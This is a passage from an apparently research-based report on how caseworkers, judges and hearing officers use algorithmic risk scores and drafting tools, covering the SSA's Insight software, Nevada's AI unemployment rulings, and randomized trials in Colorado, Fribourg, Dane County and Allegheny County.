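The closest test with real decision-makers dates from the early 1970s, when researchers worked with members of the United States Board of Parole to build an experience table. The table uses the records of similar people to predict how a prisoner will do on parole. Seeing it influenced members' own estimates of risk, mainly in cases where the statistical score was lower than expected. This is evidence that the members used the table, but not that their estimates improved.

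Later research on judges does not fill the gap. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that algorithmic advice has had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and they stress that little is known about when overrides help. The only use of modern machine learning they could identify in criminal risk assessment was at the Pennsylvania parole board. A parole board has more time and a longer file than a bail court.

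A high rate of agreement with an algorithm is not enough to show automation bias, because officials may agree just as often with a colleague. Long before that parole board had such a tool, it delegated interviews to individual members and hearing examiners, who recommended a decision. *Evaluation, Diagnosis, and Prediction in Parole Decision Making* reports a pilot study of 250 applicants in which the board's final decisions matched the interviewer's recommendation 98% of the time.

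The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides appeals over veterans' benefits, randomly selected draft decisions for review by a team of expert lawyers, who were supposed to correct substantive legal errors before the decisions went out. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, used this natural experiment and data on more than 500,000 cases to test whether checking drafts works. The reviewed cases fared no better in the courts than the others.

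Court reversals are an unreliable count of errors, as the first section explained, but their flaws should affect both groups about equally because of the random selection. The result concerns human reviewers, and software might catch different mistakes. Still, an agency that buys a program to check drafts cannot assume that fewer appeals will succeed.

### Social Security's checks on draft decisions

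The Social Security Administration uses a program called Insight to check disability decisions for roughly 30 quality issues. Insight grew out of years of record-keeping by the office that supports the Appeals Council. Staff there had mapped the agency's policies into a decision tree covering about 2,000 possible types of decision, then built an electronic form around it that recorded why each case went back to a judge. The office concluded from these records that nearly all errors were inadvertent and probably came from shortcuts that usually gave an acceptable result.

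An employee who worked on cases then proposed a program to look for such errors. The developers trained it on old hearing decisions. The fixed order of the five questions helped, because a program can find each answer more easily when every decision has the same layout.

Insight extracts the findings and reasoning from the text of a decision, combines them with the agency's data about the claimant, and applies fixed rules and machine-learning models. One check compares the claimant's date of birth with any age-related regulation that the decision cites. If the claimant is too young for the regulation to apply, the user sees an alert and a link to the policy.

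Decision writers run Insight on a draft before the judge issues the decision. Analysts who support the Appeals Council run it on issued decisions before recommending whether to uphold them. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019) found that the agency required decision writers to use the program when a decision was fully favourable to the claimant, but left it voluntary for appeals staff. By then the agency had spent over $3.4 million on Insight. The Social Security Administration (2024) still listed Insight among its AI systems in use.

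Requiring the check only for awards could have led writers to catch more mistakes in decisions that favoured claimants, if they checked every award but only some denials. The agency planned to extend the requirement to unfavourable decisions, which would remove the imbalance.

### What the evaluations measured

The agency's main study covered about 50,000 cases during the first five months in which all appeals analysts could use Insight. Analysts used it 55% to 60% of the time. Users recorded 0.9 errors per case on average, against 0.7 for non-users, and finished cases 4.7 days sooner. Superiors sent back 12.6% of users' cases for further work, compared with 21.5% for non-users.

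These differences are large, but analysts chose whether to use Insight. Careful analysts may have been more likely to try it, or analysts may have used it on the kinds of case that suit it. The returned cases are also a flawed measure, because the senior staff who checked the analysts' work used Insight themselves about a quarter of the time. An analyst who had dealt with every flag would look good to a superior reading the same flags, whether or not the flags were right.

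A second study looked at two of the quality flags and found that more than 86% of the alerts pointed to a real problem. A user who trusted every one of these alerts would therefore be misled by fewer than 14% of them, which limits errors of commission. The figure does not measure errors of omission, because it leaves out the real errors that Insight did not flag. One user told the auditors that Insight had missed several legal errors in a decision.

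The hearing offices kept less information than the appeals office. They counted how often staff used Insight and which flags appeared, but did not compare the decisions of users and non-users. The auditors therefore could not determine whether Insight had improved draft decisions or reduced remands. The agency had expected fewer remands, but told the auditors in 2019 that it could not guarantee them. Three years later, Glaze and colleagues reported internal studies that linked Insight with better and faster work, but described formal evaluations of accuracy and remands as limited.

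The auditors also surveyed staff, and 274 of the 302 who replied had used Insight. About 80% of these users thought its flags were accurate. Their views on speed depended on where they worked.

| Effect on time per case | Appeals staff (204) | Hearing-office staff (70) |
|---|---|---|
| Faster | 37% | 10% |
| No change | 32% | 46% |
| Slower | 7% | 23% |
| Other answers | 24% | 21% |

One user attributed the difference to the extra work that flags create for decision writers. Most of the feedback arrives after a draft is finished, so acting on it means rewriting part of the decision, whereas an appeals analyst only has to record the problem. A decision writer with many drafts waiting therefore has some incentive to ignore flags.

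Judges' decisions changed a great deal in the years before Insight, so before-and-after comparisons are risky. *Social Security Disability Reform and Implications for Employment* (Hoynes, Maestas and Strand, 2023) describes reforms that began in 2010 and included new training, decision-support tools and feedback to judges about common errors. Around that time, the share of claims that judges allowed fell by 22 percentage points. Judges may have stopped granting weak claims or begun refusing good ones, and the decline alone does not show how much of the change came from the tools rather than the training and feedback.

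### Flagging an error and recommending an outcome

Insight does not recommend that a judge grant or deny a claim, and it does not suggest how to fix the problems it flags. Staff see on-screen reminders to treat a flag as a starting point for their own analysis.

Suppose a draft decision finds that a claimant can stand for only two hours a day, then concludes that she can return to a job that involves standing all day. If software flags the contradiction, the writer still has to work out which statement is wrong. If the medical records support the two-hour limit, the conclusion has to change, and the claimant may win. If the limit was a typing error, the conclusion may stand. If the software had instead recommended denying the claim, the writer could have accepted that answer and deleted the limit to make the draft consistent.

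A false flag should also do less harm than a false recommendation. The user loses a few minutes checking a correct passage, and makes an error of commission only if they change it. The greater risk probably comes from drafts with no flags. Insight mainly checks whether a decision is consistent and follows policy, and a decision can meet both tests but still misjudge how much pain a claimant is in. Someone who reads an absence of flags as approval may stop looking for such mistakes. An agency would not see this in its records, because a decision with an unnoticed error looks the same there as one with no errors.

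The agency also built a model that did predict outcomes, but it withheld the predictions from the people deciding the cases so as not to prejudice them. The model estimated each pending claim's chance of success, and staff generally worked on the most promising claims first. It was not very accurate, marking about 10% of cases as likely awards when the usual rate of fully favourable decisions was 2.5% to 3%. Because the predictions affected only the order of work, mistakes delayed some claimants but did not give anyone a number to anchor on. Staff who learned how the queue worked could still have guessed that an early case was probably strong.

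### Nevada's draft rulings

Nevada has built a tool that proposes the outcome of an unemployment appeal and writes the ruling. After the pandemic, the state's employment department had a large backlog of appeals and too few referees to hear them. The department began working with Google in September 2023, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025).

The referee still holds the hearing, over Zoom. Software transcribes it, and the tool compares the transcript with Nevada's unemployment law and relevant past appeals, then produces a recommended decision. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* describes the method as retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up relevant documents and then writes its answer from them. The referee is supposed to verify the findings and the sections of law,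 and no ruling takes effect without the referee's approval.

The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that the tool should take about five minutes to produce a ruling, and the referee's review should add 10 to 30 minutes. Without the tool, the work takes anywhere from 10 minutes to several hours. An appeal would therefore take 15 to 35 minutes with the tool, which is longer than the quickest cases take now. Any savings must come from complicated cases, where a draft has the most room for error and a proper check takes longest. Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* quotes a critic who said the tool would save time only "if the review is very cursory".

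The department has tested the tool on old appeals. In some tests it cited the wrong Nevada law, and in others it did not use all the documents in the appeal. The director, Christopher Sewell, says his staff have fixed both problems. A wrong citation is fairly easy to catch, because the referee can look it up. An overlooked document is harder to catch, because a ruling that ignores a doctor's letter can read as smoothly as one that considers it. To notice the omission, the referee has to remember the letter or go back to the file.

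Google's contract requires a 90% success rate, meaning that state workers judge nine out of ten rulings to be correct. The state wants a somewhat higher rate. If workers read the tool's ruling before reaching their own view, some of their approval could be deference. The rate is also hard to interpret without knowing the mix of cases. For example, if referees had upheld the department's original decision in 85 of 100 appeals, a program that always upheld it would score 85%.

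A comparison with referees working alone would be more useful, but the published accounts give no figure for their accuracy. Suppose referees alone decide 95 of 100 appeals correctly, and the tool's drafts are right in 90. With the drafts, referees would have to correct five of the ten wrong ones, without spoiling any of the others, just to be as accurate as they were alone. Wrong drafts could substantially reduce the accuracy of referees who do well alone, as wrong suggestions did for Los Angeles caseworkers on questions they usually got right.

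The project is well behind its first schedule. In 2024, The Nevada Independent reported that officials hoped to speed up appeals that summer. According to *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026), an Associated Press story that Arab Times dates to March 2026, the department had by then spent about $1.1 million of a planned $2.6 million and expected to start using the tool within weeks. The pandemic backlog had already subsided. The state does not need a claimant's consent to use the tool on an appeal.

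### Inferences about deference in hearings

No experiment has varied the features of a hearing while officers used an algorithm. How independence, testimony, written reasons and caseload affect officers' deference to the algorithm must therefore be inferred from related evidence and from how each tool works.

Independence should make officers more willing to disagree with algorithmic advice. Chand and Schreckhise (2020), in *Independence in Administrative Adjudications*, surveyed 194 federal administrative judges and found that immigration judges, whose agency can evaluate their performance, were more open to deference and influence than Social Security judges, whom the law protects from such evaluation. The survey asked about outside pressures, including interest groups, so it is weak evidence about algorithms. Immigration officers, who have less independence than either group, almost never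 override a risk tool's advice to detain, and *Risk Assessment as Policy* suggests this may be because they lack independence.

If that reasoning is right, changes in employment law could affect how officials use software. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration Action Against Social Security Judges Threatens Fair Access to Benefits* describes a recent dispute over removing administrative law judges without cause as a major assault on their independence. A judge who fears dismissal may be less willing to depart from the advice of a tool the agency favours.

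Live testimony should make officers defer less to algorithmic advice, because it gives them information the tool may lack and lets them form a view before any advice arrives. A Nevada referee hears both sides before the draft appears, whereas a parole commissioner may read the risk score before meeting the prisoner. The experiments that Berger and colleagues pooled suggest that a view formed first is hard to change.

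Nevada's tool also works from a transcript of the hearing, which removes much of the referee's information advantage. The transcript omits mainly how people spoke and behaved. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi class demeanour among the cues that stand out to a judge but predict little. A referee who rejects a draft because a witness seemed nervous could well replace a sound ruling with a worse one.

Written reasons could reduce automation bias or increase it, depending on who writes them. An officer who has to explain a conclusion may discover that the evidence does not support it, but one who receives a fluent draft can skip that step. Social Security judges have long signed decisions that other people drafted, but the judge chooses the outcome first and instructs the writer. In Nevada the tool proposes the outcome and the referee responds to it. The referee could get some of the benefit of the older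 arrangement by noting a provisional decision straight after the hearing.

Caseload targets probably raise deference, because checking is the easiest part of the work to cut. Social Security judges decided nearly 425,000 cases in 2024. If there were still about 1,500 judges, they averaged more than one case each per working day. Waiting times have since come down. *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says*, in the Washington Examiner, gives an average of 265 days at the hearing stage, compared with 543 at the end of the 2016 fiscal year. The agency credits better technology among other things, but checking could have improved or worsened as hearings got faster.

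An opinion article in The Nevada Independent argues that a Nevada referee who keeps rejecting drafts will look like the bottleneck in a process that is meant to be fast and that uses a system the director has publicly championed.

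## Randomized trials on live cases

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish three questions about a risk tool: how well it predicts, whether it predicts better than people, and whether people decide better with its help. The last is the hardest to answer. An agency can try to answer it by giving staff the advice in a random selection of real cases and then tracking what happens to the people concerned. Caseworkers at a child-protection agency in Colorado and at employment offices in Switzerland have taken part in such trials, as has a judge in Wisconsin. The judge's results matter here because no comparable trial with hearing officers appears to exist.

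### Child protection in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested whether a risk score helps social workers choose which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. In one of Colorado's largest counties, teams of about six social workers review new reports each weekday morning and send an investigator to about 30% of the families.

The score runs from 1 to 20 and predicts whether the agency will remove the child from home within two years. At a score of 1 the chance of removal is below 0.5%, and at 20 it is 48%. The model relies mostly on the household's earlier contact with child protection and does not use what the latest caller reported. It scores 0.76 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect tool scores 1, which is a little better than the pretrial tools in the previous section.

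For 17 months from November 2020, a program randomly decided whether the team could see each new household's scores. The household kept that status if somebody reported it again. The trial covered 4,681 children on 2,832 reports. After the team heard the caller's account, one member, usually the supervisor, looked up the scores, and the team discussed the family until everyone agreed on what to do. Looking up the scores was voluntary and managers did not check, but the teams wrote down a score for at least 73% of the children whose scores they could see. The investigators who later visited families did not have the tool.

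The scores did not change how many families the teams investigated or lead the teams to investigate high-scoring children more often. An earlier draft of the paper reported that teams with scores investigated slightly fewer high-scoring children and slightly more low-scoring ones. Grimon and Mills have withdrawn that finding. It was only marginally significant (p = 0.098), and it came from including 544 children whose cases had gone to overflow groups that did not use the tool.

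The children's outcomes did change. The researchers linked the agency's files to statewide hospital and emergency-room records for the 3,431 children reported in the first year, and counted visits starting 30 days after the report. The ranges in this table are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Hospital visits per 100 children | Without scores | Change with scores | 95% range for the change |
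|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 21.0 | −6.0 | −10.7 to −1.3 |
| High priority (such as emergencies) | 66.0 | −10.0 | −21.0 to +1.0 |
| Avoidable emergency-room visit | 16.8 | −2.0 | −6.3 to +2.3 |
| Assault or self-harm | 2.0 | −0.7 | −1.6 to +0.2 |
| Maltreatment recorded by the hospital | 1.3 | −0.1 | −1.0 to +0.7 |

Visits for injuries fell by 29%, though the true fall could plausibly be from 6% to 51%. The other four measures fell too, but not by enough to rule out chance. Recorded maltreatment, the most direct of the five measures, was too rare for the trial to show an effect either way.

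An index combining all five measures fell by 0.061 standard deviations, which is significant at the 5% level. The drop is slightly smaller, and significant only at the 10% level, when the analysis includes children from the last months of the trial. It is not significant when the index counts whether a child had each kind of visit instead of how many, so a small number of children with many visits probably account for much of the gain. The share of children in the worst 1% on the index fell from 1.6% to 0.5%, a difference of about 20 children.

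### How a score can help a team that does not follow it

Suppose a team investigates three of ten children who all score 18, and two of the ten are in danger. The score cannot help the team choose which three to investigate. The team will agree with the score equally often whether it picks both of the children in danger or neither, but it protects no one if it picks neither.

Grimon and Mills argue that the scores improved this kind of choice. Piecing together a family's history takes effort, and a team that gets the history as one number can concentrate on the new allegation, which the model doesn't use. The history and the allegation can suggest different decisions. A child with no record will have a low score even if the caller clearly alleges sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate, and a child with a long record will have a high score even if the call describes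 nothing that legally counts as abuse or neglect. The workers practised on examples like these before the trial.

The paper puts the idea in a model in which a team blends its impression of a child with what it knows about the average child:

Estimated risk = (1 − γ) × average risk + γ × impression of this child

Here γ is the reliability of the impression, meaning the share of the variation in impressions that comes from real differences between children rather than noise. Suppose the average risk is 20 on an invented 100-point scale, and one child looks like a 60 and another like a 10. With a reliability of 0.5, the team's estimates are 40 and 15. If the tool raises reliability to 0.8, they become 52 and 12. The team relies less on the average and, on the whole, gets closer to each child's true risk.

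Random assignment allows a test of this, because children whose scores the team could see faced the same average risks before any decision as children whose scores it could not see. If uninvestigated children did better when the team had scores, the team must have been better at recognising which children were safe to leave alone. The harm index for uninvestigated children was 0.074 standard deviations lower when the team had scores, a difference significant only at the 10% level. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had scores, compared with 6% when it did not. The overall fall in harm came almost entirely from complicated reports, such as those where the team's notes recorded uncertainty, which is where a better grasp of the history should help most.

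The notes are weaker evidence. Teams with scores mentioned siblings or custody somewhat more often than teams without them (63% of the time against 59%) and used more words about time, such as "new" or "prior" (69% against 65%). The researchers chose these word lists after two standard methods of text analysis had found no patterns, and when they registered the trial they had not planned to use the notes.

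The effect sizes also raise a difficulty. Teams left about 69% of the children uninvestigated, so the fall of 0.074 among them accounts for about 0.05 of the overall fall of 0.061. But better selection alone would only move at-risk children into the investigated group, and harm there should have risen by a matching amount. It did not rise, so taken at face value, the figures imply that investigators prevented practically all of the extra harm. Investigations may be that effective when they reach the right families, but the estimates are imprecise enough to be consistent with a smaller benefit.

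Grimon and Mills also cannot rule out that the prompt to think about the family's past mattered more than the number on the screen.

Racial disparities also narrowed. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool investigated Black children 43 percentage points more often than other children, compared with about 2 points for teams with the tool. But the agency's records identified only 170 children in the trial as Black. The narrowing is no longer statistically significant when the researchers add race data from hospitals, or when they use the full 20-point scale, as they had originally planned.

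Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in this rule's favor, that no child would have been worse off for losing an investigation. The teams with scores still did slightly better, but by less than the margin of error. This is suggestive evidence that teams and scores complement each other, but it depends on assumptions about how much good an investigation does. Comparing who would be investigated requires almost no assumptions. Ranking by score alone would have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families than teams without scores did.

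### Employment offices in Fribourg

The Swiss canton of Fribourg tried a tool that predicted how many days each newly unemployed person would need to find a job, in order to spot people at risk of long-term unemployment and help them early. Arni and Körtner analysed the results for 3,183 job seekers who registered between October 2013 and February 2014 and the 86 caseworkers who advised them.

After the first meeting, the caseworker recorded impressions of the job seeker, such as motivation and the quality of their applications, and estimated how long the person would be unemployed. A "barometer" on the screen then showed the prediction and its risk band for a random half of each caseworker's job seekers. Because each caseworker had cases with and without the barometer, differences between caseworkers cannot explain the results.

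The tool's predictions explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, while the caseworkers' own estimates explained 3.3%. Both underestimated this, the tool by an average of 65 days and the caseworkers by 82. Caseworkers found the questionnaire a burden, and most refused to fill it in until supervisors made it nearly compulsory.

The evidence that caseworkers changed their minds is weak. About three months later, the researchers had second estimates for only 37% of the cases. Among people with a predicted duration of 90 days or less, caseworkers who had seen the prediction lowered their estimates by about 24 days relative to those who had not. For longer predictions there was little difference. If the shift is real, it would count as automation bias, because the predictions contained so little information that even a modest shift gave them too much weight.

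The effect on caseworkers' behaviour is clearer. When the prediction was short, they became about 6 percentage points more likely to hold a second meeting within 30 days. When it was longer, they became about 1 point less likely, which could easily be chance. On average, they made little change to their other decisions, such as sanctions, places on training programmes or the number of applications they demanded. National guidelines recommend the fewest meetings for the most employable people, so the extra meetings went to those who were supposed to need them least.

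Combining the prediction with the caseworker's earlier estimate gives nine groups. The figures are calculated from the paper's regression estimates, and most have wide margins of error.

| Caseworker's own estimate | Prediction of 90 days or less | Prediction of 91–180 days | Prediction over 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days or less | +13 points | +6 points | −4 points |
| 91–180 days | 0 | −7 points | −1 point |
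| Over 180 days | +6 points | −2 points | 0 |

*Change in the chance of a second meeting within 30 days when the caseworker saw the prediction*

People with short predictions left unemployment for a job sooner if their caseworker had seen the prediction. The share who had found a job within three months was about 7 percentage points higher. After a year the gap was about 5 points and less certain. Their later earnings and their chances of becoming unemployed again did not measurably change, so they do not seem to have taken worse jobs. People with long predictions, whom the canton had meant to help, found work no faster.

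### The prediction as a benchmark

A caseworker who wants to shorten unemployment, and who believes that help does more for people facing a long spell, should spend more time on people predicted to have one. Arni and Körtner explain the opposite result by how supervisors judge caseworkers.

Half of a Swiss employment office's performance score depends on how quickly people stop drawing benefits, and most supervisors check the score at least monthly. Without a prediction, a supervisor who sees a long spell of unemployment cannot easily tell whether the caseworker did too little or the person was hard to place. If the tool predicted 60 days and the spell lasts 150, its length is harder to blame on circumstances.

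In the model, the supervisor expects a case to end within a benchmark, which is the predicted duration multiplied by a tolerance κ (kappa). The caseworker expects the person to be out of work for D days without extra help, and effort, on a scale from 0 to 1, shortens this to D × (1 − effort). The least effort that meets the benchmark is:

Minimum effort = 1 − (κ × predicted duration) ÷ D

The formula gives these results for a hypothetical job seeker whom the caseworker expects to be out of work for 100 days, with a supervisor who allows exactly the predicted duration (κ = 1).

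| Predicted duration | Minimum effort | Caseworker's position |
|---|---|---|
| 150 days | 0 | Meets the benchmark without extra help |
| 80 days | 0.2 | Can meet it with some extra help |
| 20 days | 0.8 | Is unlikely to meet it whatever they do |

A second version of the model allows for luck, so that effort only lowers the chance of missing the benchmark. An extra meeting protects the caseworker most when the expected duration is close to the benchmark. The caseworker will probably meet a benchmark of 150 days and miss one of 20 days, with or without the extra meeting. Under this model, caseworkers should therefore add most effort when the prediction is short and they also expect a short spell. That group had the largest increase of the nine, 13 points. The 6-point increase for people with a short prediction whom the caseworker expected to be out of work for a long time fits less well,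 but it could be chance.

The obvious rival explanation is cream-skimming, or concentrating on easy clients because caseworkers get credit for successes but not for taking on difficult cases. But when caseworkers had no prediction, they did not hold more early meetings with people they expected to find work quickly, as they would have if they cream-skimmed generally.

Recommendations seem to have given bail judges in Kentucky reputational cover, but the benchmark has the opposite effect, because a favourable prediction removes an excuse for a bad result.

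Fear of blame is a plausible explanation for the extra meetings, but it is untested. Arni and Körtner built their model to account for results they already had. The model depends on supervisors seeing the predictions, and the trial did not vary whether they could. A favourable barometer might instead have made caseworkers think one more meeting would be enough to get the person into a job. Hiding the predictions from supervisors in half of the offices would separate the two explanations. The extra meetings should disappear in those offices if fear of blame caused them, and continue if optimism did.

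### Bail in Dane County, Wisconsin

In Dane County, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment scores the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime, using criminal history and age but not race or gender. A fixed formula then combines the scores with some local considerations to recommend a signature bond or cash bail.

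*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the first paper on the trial, calls it the first real-world field experiment of its kind. Raji and Liu note that the trial had only one judge, who saw the assessment only in even-numbered cases. The figures below come from the counts in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), which analyses interim data.

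| | Assessment hidden (943 cases) | Assessment shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge demanded cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge demanded cash bail when the formula recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Judge chose a signature bond when the formula recommended it | 85.1% | 88.6% |

The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it. Seeing it raised the match rate by 5.6 percentage points, or about one case in 18. The judge moved toward the recommendations both for and against cash bail, so the number of people who faced cash bail hardly changed. Accuracy could have risen by at most about six percentage points, unless the judge also changed some decisions away from the recommendation.

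### Measuring accuracy when outcomes are missing

Ben-Michael and colleagues count a signature bond as correct if the person would stay out of trouble when released on one, and cash bail as correct otherwise. When a judge demands cash bail, nobody can see how the person would have behaved on a signature bond, so the unnecessary demands can't be counted.

The researchers can use the trial to calculate how much the assessments changed the number of people who faced unnecessary bail. Because chance decided which cases came with an assessment, the share of people who would have behaved well on a signature bond should be the same in both groups. Each of those people either got a signature bond, which the records show, or faced unnecessary bail. As a hypothetical example, if 20 more of them got a signature bond in one group, 20 fewer must have faced unnecessary bail.

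| Per 1,000 cases | Assessment hidden | Assessment shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, stayed out of trouble | 560 | 580 |
| Signature bond, got into trouble | 140 | 120 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 300 |

The change in the total number of errors is then:

Change in errors = change in wrong releases − change in right releases

Per 1,000 cases, wrong releases fell by 20 and right releases rose by 20. Each added right release meant one less unnecessary bail, so the judge made 40 fewer errors. This reduction is the same however many people would have behaved well. Unnecessary bail fell from 190 cases to 170 if 750 of every 1,000 would have, and from 290 to 270 if 850 would have.

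Besides random assignment, the method assumes that the assessment affects the person's behaviour only through the judge's decision, so a judge who told defendants their scores would spoil the comparison. It also assumes that seeing the assessment in one case doesn't affect the judge's decisions in others. The researchers used only first arrests to make this second assumption more credible. Raji and Liu still doubt it. Their models suggest that a judge may pay less attention to scores when only some cases have them, and they think the judge might also apply lessons from the scores to the other cases. Either would hide part of the assessment's effect.

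In the real data, the judge's error rate was no different with the assessment than without it. With one judge and fewer than 1,000 cases in each group, the trial could have missed a small gain or loss.

### The recommendation on its own

The trial never let the formula decide a case, so estimating its accuracy takes a further step. Only the cases where the judge and the formula disagreed affect how its accuracy compares with the judge's, because in the rest both were right or both were wrong.

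In the 948 cases with the assessment, the judge chose a signature bond against a recommendation of cash bail 162 times, and the records show how those people behaved. The judge demanded cash bail against a recommended signature bond 70 times, and how those people would have behaved on a signature bond is unknown. If 30 of the 162 got into trouble, the judge would have been wrong about those 30 and the formula about the other 132, a difference of 102 errors. Even if the formula was right in all 70 unknown cases, it would still have made 32 more errors than the judge.

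With these counts, the formula certainly did worse if 45 or fewer of the 162 got into trouble. If more did, the missing outcomes could change the answer, and the method gives a range instead of a single figure. The researchers narrow the range by also using the cases where the judge did not see the assessment.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that, for missed court dates and violent crime, the recommendations alone produced significantly more errors than the judge did, whether or not the judge saw the assessment. The formula tended to recommend cash bail for people who would not have needed it. A large language model in place of the judge also did worse.

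This result depends partly on treating the two kinds of error as equally bad, which favours leniency when misconduct is rare. If 5 people in 100 would commit a violent crime, demanding bail from all 100 counts as 95 errors and releasing them all counts as 5. Anyone who thinks one violent crime is more than 19 times as bad as one unnecessary demand for bail would prefer demanding bail from everyone. Readers can apply their own weighting by multiplying the change in right releases by how bad they consider unnecessary bail relative to the other error.

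The definition of a correct decision is also narrow because it ignores whether cash bail would have prevented the trouble. Some people given cash bail pay it and go home, while some given a signature bond stay in jail because another authority wants them held.

### Influence without agreement

Comparing the Dane County and Colorado trials only by how often staff matched the advice would rank them in the wrong order. In Dane County, the judge agreed with the recommendation more often but made no fewer errors. In Colorado, teams investigated high-scoring children no more often than before, yet the children seem to have come to less harm. In Fribourg, caseworkers received no recommendation but still changed whom they met, in the opposite direction to the one the canton intended.

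None of the trials directly counted how often staff accepted wrong advice, so the advice in Dane County could have caused some errors and prevented others even though the error rate did not change.

In Colorado, the score left out the caller's allegation, so workers had important information that it did not reflect. Teams discussed each family for about 11 minutes on average, and managers did not monitor whether they used the score. In Fribourg, the algorithm already used the caseworkers' impressions of the job seeker, and supervisors judged caseworkers on how long people stayed unemployed. These differences may explain why a prediction helped the people most at risk in Colorado but not in Fribourg, though the trials also differed in the quality of the tool, the type of decision and the country.

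## Child protection: records and transcripts from tools in use

For two and a half years, a software fault gave hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, wrong risk scores for some families without the workers knowing. The trials on live cases did not count how often staff accepted wrong advice, but the county's records almost make such a count possible. Two more studies, from other counties, follow child-protection teams that used similar scores in their meetings.

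### How hotline screening works

When somebody reports possible abuse or neglect, a call screener recommends whether the agency should investigate. In Allegheny County, each report takes 25 to 35 minutes. The screener hears the caller's account and can search a county database for everyone involved. The database covers criminal records, public benefits, mental-health services and earlier contact with child protection. It holds hundreds of items, far too many to weigh systematically during a call.

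A caller's report can conflict with the records. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post by a researcher who sat beside a screener, describes a report that a couple were using cocaine and had left their one-year-old unsupervised in a filthy house. The couple's records showed past drug problems. But a worker who visited found the house clean, the mother a year sober and at home full-time, and the father employed, although he said he was using drugs again.

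In August 2016, the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which reduces the database records to one number from 1 to 20. One statistical model estimates each child's chance of being removed from home, and a second estimates the chance of another report to the hotline. The program converts each estimate to the 20-point scale and shows the screener only the highest score for any child from either model. Suppose a report names two children. The first scores 9 for removal and 16 for another report, and the second scores 12 and 7. The screener sees a 16 but not which child or model it came from.

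The score summarises the family's past, so it leaves out what the caller has just described. The county meant the score to help when a call is vague or incomplete.

Screeners can depart from most scores without permission. If any child's removal score is 18 or higher, the program labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", and closing it without an investigation requires a supervisor's approval. *AI Mismatches* (2025) describes this as a separate override process for supervisors who think the risk is lower. Neither the two children in the example nor a displayed score of 19 from the model for repeat reports would trigger the label. Some reports, such as those of sexual abuse, go to an investigator by law whatever the score.

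*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a 2021 American Civil Liberties Union survey, which found that 26 states had considered using predictive analytics in child welfare.

### What screeners did with wrong scores

Fogliato and colleagues analysed 11,802 reports on which Allegheny screeners had a real choice. A fault in the scoring program made it read some database entries as zero, so a family with several earlier investigations could receive a score as if it had none. The researchers recalculated the scores from the correct entries and found that most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, and the wrong ones were usually too low.

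Researchers can use errors in displayed scores to test whether screeners simply follow the number. Suppose two groups of reports both display a 13, but one group should have displayed an 18. Screeners who simply follow the displayed score will investigate both groups equally often. If they investigate the second group more often, something other than the displayed score must be influencing them.

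| Reports that displayed a score of 11 to 15 | Investigated | Agency opened a case after investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed score was too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Displayed score was correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

Screeners were about twice as likely to order an investigation when a family's displayed score was too low, and investigators then opened cases for more of these families. This suggests that screeners avoided many errors of omission. They also ordered investigations for around 30% of the reports that displayed the very lowest scores, but for only a very small share of the reports whose correct score was that low.

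The label that staff needed a supervisor's approval to override provides a second test. Staff investigated 66% of all reports that carried the label and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. The 66% includes the mistaken ones, so the gap between correctly and mistakenly labelled reports is somewhat larger than nine points. Screeners and supervisors together therefore followed a wrong label less often than a right one, even though overriding it took extra work. The 57% is still well above the average of about 45%. However, some of those families may have had a correct score of 16 or 17 and a good case for an investigation, so the figure is not a count of errors of commission.

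Screeners did take the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its launch, but the mix of reports changed. The investigation rate for families whose correct score would have earned the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%, with a sharp jump in the month of the launch. The agency opened a new case for 21% of investigated families, up from 18% before the launch.

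These results are hard to reconcile with another finding from the same data. Among families whose correct score qualified them for the label, screeners investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. If that finding holds, the displayed score cannot have caused the whole jump to 71%. The launch may also have prompted screeners to look more carefully at family histories in every call.

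### Did the screeners notice the errors?

Screeners could correct for a faulty score without realising it was faulty, because the family's real history was still visible in the database. Officials who read the file will depart from many wrong scores in this way. This protects the families concerned but does not get the fault repaired, and the fault lasted until February 2019.

The caller's account could explain part of the result, because families with long records may also prompt more alarming calls. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, examined 14,475 reports from the period of the fault. Among reports with the same displayed score, screeners' investigation rate was 27 percentage points higher when the score was too low than when it was correct. The gap fell to 12 points after the researchers adjusted for the month, the supervisor and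 details such as the type of abuse alleged and the children's ages. They could not adjust for factors such as the caller's tone of voice or background noise, so the effect of the family's records alone could be even smaller.

The recalculated scores may also reflect information recorded after the call. For example, the person named as the suspected abuser can change in that time. If an investigation led staff to correct a family's records, the recalculated score might rise and make the original look too low. Fogliato and colleagues think such changes had much less effect than the fault, but they cannot tell from their data how often an investigation caused one.

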